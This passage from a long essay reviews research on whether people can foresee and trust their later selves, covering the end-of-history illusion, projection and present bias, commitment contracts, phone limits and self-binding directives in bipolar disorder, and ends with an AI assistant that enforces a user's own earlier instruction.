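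This is a problem for anyone who hopes to decide whose judgment counts by asking whether the later self is still the same person. Young Pyotr, the socialist count, thinks acquiring a landowner's opinions would be a decline, so he will probably feel that the older man isn't really him. The older Pyotr thinks he has grown up, so he may well feel continuous with the young man and entitled to speak for him. They would then disagree about whether they are the same person for much the same reason they disagree about land. Molouki and Bartels's studies asked people to anticipate changes, so they bear mainly on the young man's reaction, and the older man's is a guess.

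Parfit's verdict on Anna's promise assumed that too little of the young Pyotr had survived, regardless of how anyone felt about it. But readers' sense that Pyotr has become someone else may depend on which way his politics changed, and so may their sympathy with the verdict.

The same problem arises for a person who is willing to defer to later selves only if she can recognise them as herself. If she recognises herself mainly in those who have improved by her present standards, she is still using her present values to decide which selves to defer to.

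### Care without trust

Nearly all these experiments measure how much people care about their future selves, usually by how much money they will leave them, but not whether people trust their future selves' judgment. People can care about someone without trusting their judgment, or the reverse. A father may work nights to pay for his daughter's education but not let her choose her own bedtime, and a patient may do exactly what his surgeon says without caring about the surgeon's finances.

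Parfit's best-known remarks are also about care. He discussed a boy who starts smoking, hardly caring that he may suffer for it fifty years later, and compared future selves to future generations. Both, he wrote, "have no vote, so their interests need to be specially protected". Someone can agree that their future self's interests need protection and still not want that self to have a say in their decisions.

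Later researchers have largely kept to the same subject. In *A Review of Temporal Self-Perceptions Among Emerging Adults*, McMichael and Kwan (2025) divide people's perception of their future selves into three parts: how similar or connected they feel to that self, how vividly they imagine it, and how positively they regard it. This division doesn't include how much people trust their future self's judgment. *Stimulating Future-Oriented Thinking and Goal-Achievement Through the Future Self Using Virtual Reality*, a report on a randomized trial, compares the bond with a future self to closeness with other people, which affects how much we will sacrifice for them.

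Care and trust probably go together to some extent. Christiano handed over to tomorrow's self in the delegation chain because he trusts similar versions of himself, and the circles measure similarity. But similarity can also be a reason for distrust, as it is for a gambler who knows he will be just as prone to gamble on Friday as he is today.

A gift of money also involves a little trust, because the later self decides how to spend it. In one experiment, Bartels and Urminsky offered 118 young adults a chance to win a gift certificate that would be worth more if they waited a year for it. Some had to name the shop at once, while others could put off choosing among twenty shops until the certificate became usable. People were more willing to wait for the larger certificate when their later self could choose the shop.

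Half of the participants had first read that their identity was likely to change radically in young adulthood. They were less patient than those who had read that it would stay stable, but they seemed to care about as much as the others about leaving the choice of shop open. So feeling disconnected made people less generous to their later selves, with no sign that it made them less willing to let those selves choose. However, an experiment of this size could easily have missed a modest difference. Letting a later self choose between shops also requires very little trust, because that self will know better what she needs and is unlikely to spend a gift certificate on something that goes against her earlier ideals.

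None of the studies described here asked people whether they would let a later self overrule them about something they care about now. A researcher could ask people who are thinking of leaving their profession to imagine a sealed, perfectly reliable forecast of what they will think about it in ten years, and then ask whether they would agree, before reading it, to follow it. The researcher could tell some participants that their later selves will simply know more, and others that those selves will care about different things. Comparing the answers with the same people's choice of circles would show whether feeling close to a later self is strongly related to trusting it.

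## Can people foresee what they will come to think?

Nobody can get a perfectly reliable forecast of her own future opinions. A woman deciding whether to leave a decision to her later self has to imagine that self, and she may imagine it badly. If Alice puts her neighbour in charge of her savings because she thinks he is careful, and he turns out to bet on horses, she has trusted him for a quality he doesn't have. She would make much the same mistake if she left a decision to herself at seventy, wrongly assuming she would still think as she does at forty.

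Someone who leaves decisions to her future self needs a fair idea of what that self will care about. She doesn't have to predict each decision, just as a client can hire a lawyer without knowing what he will advise. Psychologists have tested how well people can predict what they will care about, and have mostly found that people underestimate how much they will change.

### The end-of-history illusion

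The best-known evidence comes from *The End of History Illusion* by Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013). They recruited 7,519 adults aged 18 to 68 through the website of a French television show about happiness. Everyone took a ten-question personality test twice, first as themselves now, and then either as they would have answered ten years earlier or as they expected to answer in ten years. The researchers compared the predictions people made at each age with the recollections of people ten years older, from 18 and 28 up to 58 and 68. People predicted less change than those ten years older remembered, and the gap was about the same at all ages.

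Matching the ages matters because personality changes more slowly as people get older. Someone who expects less change in the next ten years than in the last ten may be right. In *Normative based beliefs as a basis for perceived changes in personality traits*, young adults thought they had become more open and outgoing but didn't expect that to continue, which roughly fits how those traits usually develop. Quoidbach's two groups described the same ten years of life, so this slowdown can't explain the gap between them.

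Another 2,717 adults rated the importance of ten values, such as success and security. The gap between reported and predicted change was about three times as large for values as for personality (standardised coefficients of 0.46 and 0.14). A further 7,130 people said whether their best friend and their favourite music, food, hobby and type of holiday had changed over the past ten years, or would change over the next ten, and the coefficient for these preferences was 0.19. The gaps for values and preferences both narrowed with age, but people over fifty still showed them.

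The researchers also asked 170 adults about concerts. Some said they would pay an average of $129 now to see their favourite band in ten years. Others said they would pay only $80 to see the band they had loved ten years ago play in the coming week. Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, objected that this comparison is unfair because fans looking back may have heard ten years of disappointing albums, or have already seen the band many times.

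Jarrett also raised a subtler problem. Suppose Nadia thinks she is equally likely to become two points more outgoing or two points less. Her best single guess is that she'll stay as she is, so her predicted change is zero. Yet in ten years she will report a change of two points, whichever way it went. If x is her score now, X is her future score and E means the average over what might happen, then

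|E(X) − x| ≤ E|X − x|

The left side is the change she predicts, and the right side is the change she should expect to see when she looks back. So a group of people with perfect insight into their own prospects could still show the gap.

Quoidbach and colleagues partly addressed this by asking 1,163 people how much they had "changed as a person", or would, without asking in what direction. The gap between reported and predicted change remained. The results on preferences are weaker evidence, because someone who sees a 40% chance of having a new best friend in ten years should still answer "the same". The researchers had collected those answers on a four-point scale from "certainly the same" to "certainly different", which let people express some doubt. On that scale the coefficient was 0.06, about a third of the one reported in the main text.

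The most obvious objection is that memory may exaggerate past change. One check used data from 3,808 Americans who had taken a personality test twice, roughly ten years apart. The agreement between their two sets of scores was 0.52, where 1 would mean that nobody had changed. In the French sample, the agreement was 0.51 between present and remembered scores, and 0.65 between present and predicted scores. This suggests that people remembered about the right amount of change but predicted too little. But the Americans had taken a different test, and some of their measured change was noise, because people who take a test twice answer a little differently even if they haven't changed.

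### Following the same people

A better test is to record people's predictions and check them later. Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky (2017), in *A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change*, followed 155 college students for a year and 203 others for four months that included their graduation. The students predicted how they would next answer questions about their personality and values, and later tried to recall their earlier answers. On average, their answers changed more than they had predicted. They also changed more than the students later remembered, whereas critics of the end-of-history illusion had suspected that people overestimate how much they have changed.

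Part of what looks like poor foresight may be noise here too, because people can answer the same question slightly differently on different days. The students underestimated how much their personalities would change on a five-question test, where people's scores two weeks apart correlated at 0.80, but not on a more reliable ten-question test, where the correlation was 0.92. They also underestimated how much their values would change, but Molouki and colleagues give no such correlation for the values questions.

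Students in the year-long study mostly failed to foresee getting worse. On the five-question test, those whose scores fell had predicted a gain of nearly 4 points out of 100, but lost about 12 on average. Students whose scores rose gained 13, after predicting about 8. People also find it easier to identify with an improved self. So when they decide whether to hand over a choice to their later self, the self they picture is likely to be better than the real one and easier to identify with.

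In a longer test, a survey asked American adults to predict their life satisfaction about ten years ahead, then asked them to rate it when the time came. Two teams have disagreed about the results. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2020), in *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think*, concluded that people had underestimated the change. Busseri and Harris (2020), in *Life satisfaction and the 'end of history illusion'*, found the same average error among 2,390 of the participants, who predicted a change of 0.82 points on a scale from 0 to 10 and experienced a change of 0.97. But only 36% of them had expected too little change, while 38% were right and 26% had expected too much. Both teams can be correct, because a minority who are badly wrong can move the average. Life satisfaction isn't a value, but the survey is the only one of these studies to check individual predictions over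 about a decade, and the average error was modest.

Pride in their own personalities can't fully explain why people show the illusion, because they also misjudge how stable personality is in people generally. In *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026) asked 887 Americans how much various characteristics change in the population between the ages of 15 and 90, then compared the answers with records of 166,971 people in four countries. The raters put personality traits among the most stable characteristics, but traits had changed about as much as most of the others. Culture may also matter. The magazine *The Psychologist* describes research by Brian Haas and Kazufumi Omura in which Japanese adults showed the illusion less strongly than Americans.

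### Buying a coat on a cold day

People also make errors over much shorter periods, when nothing about their values is changing. *Projection bias* is the tendency to predict one's future tastes from one's present state. People usually know which way their tastes will move but underestimate how far. Economists often model it like this:

predicted value = (1 − α) × value in the future state + α × value in the present state

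Here α ranges from 0, for perfect foresight, to 1, for someone who assumes she will always feel as she does now. In an invented example, a heavy coat is worth $200 to a woman while she is freezing and $80 in ordinary winter weather. If her α is 0.5, she predicts on a freezing day that the coat will be worth $140 to her in ordinary weather. So she buys it for $120, but returns it when it arrives in a mild week.

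In *Projection Bias in Catalog Orders*, Conlin, O'Donoghue and Vogelsang (2007) used real orders of cold-weather clothing and equipment to test how well buyers foresee their own tastes. If buyers foresaw them well, the temperature on the day they ordered shouldn't much affect whether they kept what they bought. It had a small effect, with the probability of a return 3.95% higher when the temperature that day was 30°F lower.

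The Association for Psychological Science's *The Seduction of a Sunny Day* reports a similar pattern in car sales. People bought more convertibles when the weather was unusually warm and sunny. *Weather and the Psychology of Purchasing Outdoor Movie Tickets* reports that the weather on the day of purchase also influenced people buying advance tickets for an outdoor cinema, even though they could look up a reliable forecast for the night of the film. Projection bias is one possible explanation. Another is that sunshine draws a buyer's attention to the convertible's folding roof without changing her view of what she will enjoy in winter.

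Alice did better than these shoppers because on Monday she foresaw Friday's craving. But projection bias could still mislead her on Friday. If she asks herself while hungry whether she'll be glad on Saturday that she had the burger, her hunger will probably influence her answer.

### Expecting agreement

People also tend to expect others to come around to their views. Rogers et al. (2017), in *The Belief in a Favorable Future*, asked 254 Americans what they thought about nine subjects, including abortion, climate change and cola brands, and how they expected other people's views to change. On every subject, most expected opinion to move toward their own, from 64% on basketball to 91% on support for Donald Trump.

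In another experiment, 602 people estimated how many of their fellow participants supported Trump. His supporters estimated 49% and expected the figure to rise to 57% in a year. His opponents estimated 37% and expected it to fall to 29%. This tendency to expect others to move toward one's own view also influenced their estimates of a bonus that depended on his future support, even though they could earn extra money by being accurate. The tendency was strongest when people thought of their views as matters of objective fact.

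These forecasts concern other people, and Rogers et al. didn't ask participants about their own later opinions. But the same reasoning would easily apply to those. Someone who thinks others will come to share her view as they learn more will presumably expect to hold it even more firmly herself once she has learned more. She can then agree to be governed by her later self without, as far as she can tell, giving up anything she cares about. Her consent rests on a prediction that she and her later self will agree, rather than on trust, and she may withdraw it as soon as they disagree.

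When people predict regret, they seem to make a different mistake and expect to feel more of it than they do. In 2004 Daniel Gilbert, who later worked on the end-of-history studies, and three colleagues reported experiments with subway riders, among others. The riders overestimated how much more they would regret just missing a train than missing it by several minutes. Gilbert's team thought this was because people are better at avoiding self-blame than they realise, and suggested that those who pay to avoid regret may not need to.

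This complicates Bratman's advice to stick to a plan if you would regret abandoning it. The pianist has to predict at dinner how much regret he would feel tomorrow, and if he overestimates it, he'll keep to plans he could have dropped without minding much. Missing a train is minor, though, and the regret people actually feel about marriages or careers may differ.

### Experiences that nobody can preview

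A more careful person might avoid all these errors, but the philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that care isn't always enough. Someone who has never tasted durian can't know what it tastes like from a description. Having a child is like this on a larger scale, and it may also change what the parent cares about. Paul's argument is roughly that to choose rationally between two lives in the usual way, a person has to judge how good each would be for her, which depends partly on what it would be like. If she can't know what one of them would be like until she has lived it, she can't assign it a value, so she can't choose in the usual way, however hard she thinks.

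A woman who doesn't know what parenthood is like can still get evidence about how she would rate it by asking people who have had children. Suppose she learns that, of people who resembled her before they had children, 60% now rate their lives at 9 and 40% at 3. Her expected score as a parent is 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 3 = 6.6, which she can compare with the 6 she expects if she stays childless. Pettigrew calls this the fine-graining response to the problem, because she treats her future tastes as one more thing she is uncertain about.

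Some evidence suggests that people predict their feelings better from another person's report than from imagination. In experiments that Gilbert and other colleagues published in 2009, students predicted how much they would enjoy a short speed date with a man. Their predictions were more accurate when they knew only how much another student had enjoyed meeting him than when they had seen his profile and photograph, although they expected the profile and photograph to help more.

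Paul doesn't deny that such data exist, but she objects that a woman who had always longed for a child and gave up the idea because of a survey would be living by statistics about other people rather than by her own view of her life. Paul would rather have her ask whether she wants to discover what parenthood is like and who she would become. This seems too dismissive of the survey, which could be a good reason to think again. But another of Paul's examples shows a limit to testimony. In it, all your friends have become vampires and tell you it is wonderful. They are sincere, and you would probably say the same once you had joined them, but they are judging by a vampire's tastes. You can learn from them how you would come to feel about it, but not whether you should go by that feeling now, which is the question Harman raised about the teenage mother.

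Even perfect foresight doesn't always help people choose. In an example from Pettigrew, Cheragh knows that if she writes her novel, her literary standards will rise until the book disappoints her and she wishes she hadn't written it. If she doesn't write it, her standards will stay the same and she'll wish she had.

### What people want from an AI today

People may misjudge even their current preferences. Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026), in *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, showed fifty people pairs of emails and asked which of the two they would rather have an AI help them with. Across 750 choices, people tended to want help with the emails that took more effort to write. Preference had a correlation of about 0.6 with effort and about zero with urgency. Yet when the participants ranked what mattered to them, they placed urgency slightly above effort.

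People rated urgency and effort almost equally, with average ranks of 2.06 and 2.18, so Lai and colleagues overstate the result when they call it a complete inversion. It also made little practical difference. A rule based on what people said mattered to them predicted 57.7% of their choices, slightly worse than the 58.9% for a rule that didn't ask them and weighted all four features of the emails equally. A rule based on their behaviour predicted 61.3%. Still, if people can't say why they want help with one email and not another today, their accounts of what they'll want from an assistant in ten years deserve some caution.

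### Do short steps escape these errors?

In the delegation chain, a person only has to look one day ahead. The AI predicts what will happen to her, but she chooses her successor, so her own foresight still matters. Most of the evidence that people underestimate changes in their values concerns ten-year periods, and the shortest period in any of these studies is four months.

Over a single day this error must be tiny. By Wright and colleagues' estimates, average conscientiousness changes by about 0.026 standard deviations a year, which is about 0.00007 a day. Individuals change more than averages do, but a woman who expects to have the same values tomorrow as today will nearly always be close enough. She also never has to forecast her values at seventy, because each self in the chain starts with the values the last one ended up with.

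But someone has to agree to start the chain, and she may agree because she imagines that the distant selves at its end will be much like her. The small changes add up. Between the ages of 15 and 90, average conscientiousness moves by a total of 1.91 standard deviations, but it rises and falls so much that it ends only 0.48 above where it began.

Short steps don't protect against projection bias, which works over hours and days. Tomorrow's self will have almost the same values as today's, but may be rested rather than exhausted, or sober rather than drunk. If a woman chooses her successor late at night after a quarrel with her sister, she may rule out anyone who would ring to apologise, even though she would have been willing to ring by breakfast.

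## When plans and later choices conflict, which do people back?

A person who expects to disagree with her later self can give her bank card to a friend, or tell her doctors to ignore her the next time she insists that she is well. Anyone who does this is refusing to let her later self decide, so counting such people comes closest to directly measuring how much people trust their later selves in advance. The measure is still rough, because people have several reasons for not restricting their later choices, and some who do restrict them seem to do so almost by accident.

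### The pull of today

Economists often explain broken plans by *present bias*, a tendency to give extra weight to whatever happens right now. The standard version is the *quasi-hyperbolic* model, in which a person values a series of payoffs like this:

value now = u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …)

Here u₀ is today's payoff, u₁ is tomorrow's, and so on. The ordinary discount, δ, shrinks a payoff a little more for each day of waiting. The extra discount, β, applies equally to every payoff after today. A person with a β of 1 has no present bias.

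Suppose a woman values anything after today at 0.7 of its full value and doesn't discount otherwise (β = 0.7, δ = 1). A dull task takes effort she values at −10 on the day she does it and brings a reward worth 12 a day later. The day before, she discounts both the effort and the reward, so the task is worth 0.7 × (−10 + 12) = +1.4, and she plans to do it. On the day itself, she discounts only the reward, so the task is worth −10 + 0.7 × 12 = −1.6, and she drops it. She has learned nothing new overnight, and she again plans to do the task the next day.

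With these payoffs, she would carry out her plan only if her β were at least 10/12, or about 0.83. Cheung, Tymula and Wang, in *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, pooled 86 studies and estimated an average β of 0.938 for money and 0.750 for other rewards. She would do the task if her β matched the average for money, but not if it matched the average for other rewards. The gap makes sense because people don't have to spend money the day they receive it, whereas they eat a biscuit or do a chore at a definite moment. But the range of plausible values for rewards other than money runs from 0.643 to 0.857, which includes 0.83. *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation using Convex Time Budgets* (Imai, Rutter and Camerer, 2021) compared 220 estimates and also found that they differ a great deal from one study to another.

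Calling this a bias assumes that the plan was right and the later choice was wrong. But the formula only describes the same woman ranking the same options differently at two different times. Someone could just as well argue that her mistake was planning too much effort for a later day.

### Fruit next week, chocolate today

Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in *Predicting Hunger*, offered free snacks to 200 people at their workplaces in Amsterdam. Each person chose a snack to receive a week later from apples, bananas, crisps, coated nuts and two kinds of chocolate bar. The researchers returned at the promised time and asked what the person wanted now, without mentioning the earlier choice.

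About 70 of the 99 people who had planned to have fruit switched to something unhealthy. Only about five of the 101 who had planned to have something unhealthy switched to fruit.

The researchers also varied how hungry people were by visiting either just after lunch or late in the afternoon. Hungry people planned less healthily, even for a time when they would be full, which is an example of projection bias. But hunger can't explain most of the switching. Among people who planned just after lunch for the same time on another day, 74% chose fruit, and 62% of these changed their minds when the day came, although they were about as full as before. Read and van Leeuwen compare them to smokers who promise to quit after one last cigarette. Both groups ask their later selves for self-control that they won't show now.

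This may not be distrust, because nobody asked the employees on the first day whether they wanted their choice to be final. On the second day, many of them felt they ought to take the snack they had originally picked, and the researchers had to reassure them that they could have any snack. Their plan evidently still influenced them, even though they usually didn't follow it.

In an experiment reported in *Working over Time* (2015), Ned Augenblick, Muriel Niederle and Charles Sprenger asked whether people back their earlier plans or their later choices. Over several weeks, students did tedious computer tasks, such as transcribing blurred Greek letters. They divided the tasks in advance between one working day and another a week later. When the first of those days arrived, they divided the tasks again, and a random draw decided which division they had to follow. The students gave the first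 day about 9% fewer tasks once it had arrived than they had in advance. In a companion study with money, the researchers found very little inconsistency.

Halfway through the study, the students could choose to make their earlier division of the work much more likely to count. Of the 80 who completed the study, 59% did so. Those who had put off more work in the first half were more likely to commit, so at least some of them knew they tended to put work off. The offer was free, however, and Laibson, an economist who has long worked on present bias, observes that commitment was unpopular in this experiment when students had to pay for it.

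The 9% figure may also understate the effect, because the random draw meant that a student who put off work on the day couldn't be sure of escaping it. Reddinger (2025) had people split 30 to 50 minutes of work across two weeks, and found far greater present bias when a choice's consequences were certain as well as immediate.

### Was the later choice a mistake?

People can change their plans without being weak-willed. Suppose a man always rates an apple at 5, but rates chocolate at 7 on the 60% of days when he fancies it and at 1 on the rest. Chocolate is worth 0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 1 = 4.6 to him on average, so if he has to choose a week ahead, he should choose the apple. When the day comes, he will switch to chocolate 60% of the time. He has no present bias, and when planning, he would gladly let his later self choose, because that self will know what he fancies.

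In a group of such men, many would switch in the same direction, much as the employees in Amsterdam did. This probably doesn't explain all of the employees' switches, because people who had planned on chocolate should also sometimes have found that they didn't want it, and hardly any of them switched. But it does mean that a count of changed plans overstates how often people go against their better judgment.

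Other experiments separate changed plans from present bias. Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, had people choose between smaller rewards sooner and larger ones later, then choose again as time passed. At least half of them were consistent. Of those who weren't, about half had shown no special preference for immediate rewards when they compared near and distant options at a single sitting, so something else had changed their choices. Present bias did play a part, however, in a field experiment in rural Malawi, where Giné, Goldberg and colleagues (2016), in *Revising Commitments*, let people revise their earlier plans for receiving money. Those who had seemed present-biased in an earlier survey moved more money toward the present, and so did those randomly assigned to revise their plans closer to the first payment.

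People tend to side with the plan when they see someone else depart from it. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, a 2015 study of how to infer what people want from what they do, showed participants a character who had twice gone to a vegetarian café and now ended up somewhere less healthy. The explanations they rated highest involved giving in to temptation. Participants could tell from the two earlier visits what the character normally liked, and they might have been less sure about a character with no history.

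The next step would be to show people both of their own choices and ask which one they stand by. The closest experiments used gambles instead of delays. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's *When Choices Are Mistakes*, people first said which rules of consistent choice they wanted their decisions to follow. They then chose between lotteries and could reconsider choices that broke their own rules. Many changed the choice to fit the rule. But when Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, they judged only about 30% of the clear-cut violations to be mistakes and the other 70% to be intentional.

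When a choice conflicts with their principles, people sometimes disown the choice and sometimes the principle. Dieters may not do so in the same proportions. A person comparing two lotteries is calm both when choosing and when reconsidering, while someone who has just eaten a chocolate bar is no longer in the state in which she chose it, so her answer would depend heavily on when she was asked. She might well back her choice to eat the bar if asked at half past four with it in her hand, but she might back her earlier plan if asked at seven, when she has no appetite for dinner.

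### Why so few people pay to bind themselves

There is little trade in commitments, though there ought to be a lot if people knew they were present-biased and sided with their plans. Laibson (2015), in *Why don't present-biased agents make commitments?*, notes that very little commitment has arisen in the market without the involvement of behavioural economists or their students. Even in experiments, usually only a minority of people restrict their own later choices, and they rarely pay much to do it.

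This may mean that people trust their later selves, or that they value flexibility. Laibson shows how strong the second motive can be with the example of a woman who has a task that takes an hour. Each day she leaves it undone costs her $5. Her hour may be worth anything from $0 to $40 on a given day, with all values equally likely, and her present bias, β, is 0.7. If she binds herself to do the task tomorrow, the hour will cost her $20 on average. If she leaves it to her later selves, each of them will put the task off unless the hour is worth less than about $14.70 that day. On these assumptions, the total cost, including the delays, averages about $16. If her later selves had no present bias, it would average $15.

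She correctly expects her later selves to procrastinate, but she is also right to leave the task to them, because they will know how busy they are and she doesn't. Her refusal to sign a contract shows that she trusts their information, but it is little evidence of whether she trusts their priorities. In Laibson's calculations, a $5 setup cost is enough to deter her in most of the cases where she would otherwise want a contract.

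A third reading is that people underestimate their present bias. In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2021) studied 1,248 members of an American gym and estimated an average β of 0.55, but the members behaved as if they expected it to be 0.84. Suppose a woman with those values faces the dull task, which has an immediate burden of 10 and a later benefit of 12. She expects that on the day it will be worth −10 + 0.84 × 12 = +0.08, so she trusts her later self to do it and sees no need to bind herself. Because her β is really 0.55, the task will be worth −3.4 and she won't do it.

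Low demand for commitment may understate how much people distrust their later selves, but some of that demand doesn't reflect distrust. The gym members could choose between $80 for certain and $80 only if they came at least 8 times in the next four weeks. The second option can never pay more than the first, so the only reason to choose it is the pressure it puts on a later self. Sixty-four per cent chose the second option. When the target was 12 visits, 49% did, and at 16 visits, 32% did.

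Carrera and colleagues also offered the reverse contract, which paid $80 only if the person came to the gym *fewer* than 8, 12 or 16 times. Between 27% and 34% accepted. About half of those who signed up to exercise more also signed up to exercise less, which makes no sense as self-control. Some may simply like accepting offers, or may have misjudged what the contract was worth.

Mistakes like these inflate demand even if people are equally likely to err in either direction. Carrera and colleagues give the example of a group in which only 5% want an option and 10% of choices are mistakes. Nine in ten of the people who want the option choose it, which is 4.5% of the group. One in ten of the other 95% chooses it by mistake, which adds 9.5%. So 14% end up with it, and about two-thirds of them don't want it.

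The researchers told some members how often they had gone to the gym in the past, and that people there tended to overestimate how often they would go. This made these members more realistic about their future visits and *less* keen on the contracts. Someone who knows how often she stays at home can see how easily she could lose the $80.

The same experiment included a better measure of distrust. Someone who expects to go to the gym 8 times should value an extra dollar per visit at about $8. If she would give up $10 to get it, the other $2 is presumably what she would pay to encourage her later self to go more often. By this measure, members placed a positive but not enormous value on changing their later selves' behavior, averaging $1.78 for each additional visit beyond the money they expected to earn.

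The contracts did people little good. Members assigned to the 12-visit contract came 3.51 more times on average, but many others who signed up missed their targets. Carrera and colleagues estimate that people who chose that contract ended up worse off by the equivalent of $18.69, even though they judged each person's welfare by her long-run preferences, a standard that favors the planner.

*When Commitment Fails*, a field experiment by Anett John, offered low-income people a savings account in which they set their own instalments and their own penalty for missing them. On average the offer increased bank savings substantially, but 55% of the clients defaulted and lost money. They may have underestimated how large a penalty their later selves would need to keep saving.

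In *Self-Control at Work*, data-entry workers could choose contracts that docked their pay for low output and paid nothing extra for high output. Those who chose them produced more. The workers who slacked most when payday was far off also gained most from the contracts. This link grew stronger with experience, which suggests that workers who had been offered the contracts many times had learned whether they needed them.

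Some commitment may also go unnoticed because people don't choose it as a form of commitment. Laibson (2018), in *Private Paternalism, the Commitment Puzzle, and Model-Free Equilibrium*, suggests that people accept limits by joining organisations that impose them. Some join because they know their own weakness, and others only because the members seem to be doing well. An employee may like having a strict boss without ever having thought of him as a commitment device.

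Most studies ask people for a single prediction of what they will do, which doesn't capture how unsure they are. Coutts and Toussaert (2025) have designed an experiment that lets people report this uncertainty, to test whether it leads them to restrict their later choices or keep them open.

### Limits on one's own phone

Commitment is unusually easy to study on phones, because people are tempted to use them many times a day and an app can enforce limits. In an experiment with about 2,000 American smartphone users, published in 2022, Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song gave some participants an app that let them set daily time limits for each of their other apps. Changes to a limit took effect only the next day, so users could raise the next day's limit but not the current day's.

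Using the feature was optional, and nobody paid the participants to set limits. Over twelve weeks, those who had it spent an average of 22 minutes a day less on social media, browsing and video, a fall of about 16%. Using a model of habit and temptation, the researchers estimated that self-control problems accounted for 31% of social media use. The fall in use doesn't depend on that model.

The phone limits are stronger evidence than the gym contracts that people distrust their future choices. People kept the limits in place day after day, despite many chances to loosen them for the next day. They also had less to lose, since hitting a limit meant missing some videos rather than losing the $80 that a gym member lost for missing her target. Some participants could override a limit after a short wait, and others had to wait until the next day. A wait of a few minutes makes it tedious to override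 the limit for a bad reason, but still lets people do so when they have a good one.

### Asking to be overruled

Much more is at stake for some people, such as those with bipolar disorder. During a manic episode, a person may feel better than she ever has, hardly sleep, give away her savings and wreck her marriage. She may refuse treatment because she doesn't think she is ill. After she recovers, she may be horrified and may know that it will happen again.

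A *self-binding directive* is a document in which someone with a recurring mental illness asks for treatment during a future episode even if she refuses it at the time. For example, she might ask her doctors to admit her to hospital once she has slept three hours a night for a week and started booking flights, whatever she tells them then. People also call it a Ulysses contract, after the hero who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens. It guards against the patient's own later refusal, whereas an ordinary advance refusal of treatment guards against what doctors might do.

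Tania Gergel and colleagues surveyed people in the UK who reported a diagnosis of bipolar disorder, and published the results in 2021. Of the 932 who completed the survey, 565 explained in their own words what they thought of such directives. Among these, 463 (82%) were in favour, 65 (12%) were against and 37 (7%) were undecided.

Of those in favour, 411 (89%) said their main reason was that their thinking and behaviour become distorted when they are ill. Many of them had been through this definite change before, so their distrust rests on better evidence than most people have about their later selves. A woman who has had four manic episodes knows more about what she will be like in the fifth than a forty-year-old knows about what she will value at seventy.

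People who were undecided mostly worried about practicalities, such as how to write the document and make sure it worked as intended. One practical difficulty is that sleeping only three hours may be a sign of mania, but may also be due to a new baby. Opponents had practical worries too, but some also thought that their judgment when ill was valid, or that forced treatment would violate their human rights. The objection about validity is the most fundamental, because someone who believes she sees some things more truly when manic has little reason to override her judgment in that state.

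The survey is limited because its respondents chose to take part, reported their own diagnoses and didn't have to sign anything. The 82% also leaves out the 367 people who wrote no answer. Even if all of them had been opposed, about half of the whole group would still have been in favour, which is a lot of support for something so drastic. More seriously, the survey presumably reached most people when they were fairly well, so it records the planner's view of the later self. A patient in the middle of an episode might answer quite differently. Bratman's no-regret condition could settle which self to back, since most people do recover from a manic episode, but how patients feel afterwards about treatment they had refused is a separate empirical question.

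### What the law allows

Dutch law recognises self-binding directives, and a court can use one to authorise compulsory care. The law in England and Wales is more cautious. The Mental Health Act 2025, passed in October of that year, introduces *advance choice documents*, in which people who have the capacity to decide write down what they would want if they became seriously ill. Health services must make arrangements to tell suitable patients about these documents and help them write one, and clinicians must take the documents into account. The government expected to bring the Act into force in stages over about ten years.

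Patients can use the documents to request treatment as well as refuse it, but the law gives refusals more force. Under the Act, if a detained patient has validly refused a particular medicine in advance, doctors will generally need a compelling reason and independent approval to give it to her anyway. A request to be admitted early doesn't bind them in the same way. Doctors can consider it when deciding whether to detain her, but they can do so only if she meets the legal criteria.

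The Act also tightens those criteria: doctors will have to consider how serious and likely the harm is and how soon it would happen. This protects people from being locked up too readily, but it may frustrate someone who wrote her document because she wanted help before the harm was close. She would have to hope that her account of how her episodes develop persuades the doctors that the harm is closer than it looks.

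There are sensible reasons for this difference. Doctors who wrongly follow a refusal may leave a patient without a drug that would have helped her, but doctors who wrongly follow a request for detention lock up someone who is objecting and may be well. A relative or a hospital could also pressure a person to sign such a request. Still, this means people can refuse treatment for their later selves more easily than they can insist on it.

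### A passing state or a change of values?

People seem most willing to distrust a later self when they have experienced it before and expect it to pass. The students in the Greek-letter study, the phone users and the patients with bipolar disorder all fit this description. They differ in how much they would give up to constrain that self, from nothing to their own liberty. The patients would give up the most and also have the clearest idea of what they are guarding against, and these two facts are probably related.

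None of these people were binding themselves against a lasting change in what they care about. A phone user who sets a limit at breakfast wants to spend less time scrolling, and she may still want that at midnight. Pyotr, the young socialist, signed away his estates because he feared a lasting change. People can make similar arrangements through trusts they can't revoke or lifelong vows, but the experiments on commitment haven't offered any.

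Few people go to Pyotr's lengths, perhaps because many don't expect their values to change much, as the end-of-history studies suggest. Someone who thinks she will always be a socialist has no reason to hide the deeds. Similarly, gym members who overestimated their own β saw less need to sign a contract. So the rarity of such precautions doesn't necessarily mean that people trust their later values.

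A person's words alone may not show whether a later choice reflects changed values or illness. Suppose a woman writes a directive after her second manic episode, asking for a heavy dose of a drug that flattens her moods. Ten years and three episodes later, she says she would rather risk a sixth than live so flatly. If she says this while she is well, her values have changed, and the old directive no longer reflects what she wants. If she says it after a week without sleep, the illness may be the cause, and she wrote the directive for that situation. The practical answer is to let her rewrite it whenever she has the capacity to, and to assess her capacity carefully if she is showing the warning signs she listed herself.

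Alice's assistant could treat her instruction about fast food much the same way. It could let her cancel the instruction after breakfast on a quiet Tuesday, but make her wait if she tries to cancel it at seven on a Friday evening with the menu open. This would restrain her when she's hungry but leave her free to decide, over a year, that she prefers long dinners with her friends. The instruction itself could also be a mistake. Many gym members signed up for contracts they can't have wanted, so the assistant should probably ask her again, on another quiet morning, whether she meant the instruction in the first place.

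## What regret and later approval show about a choice

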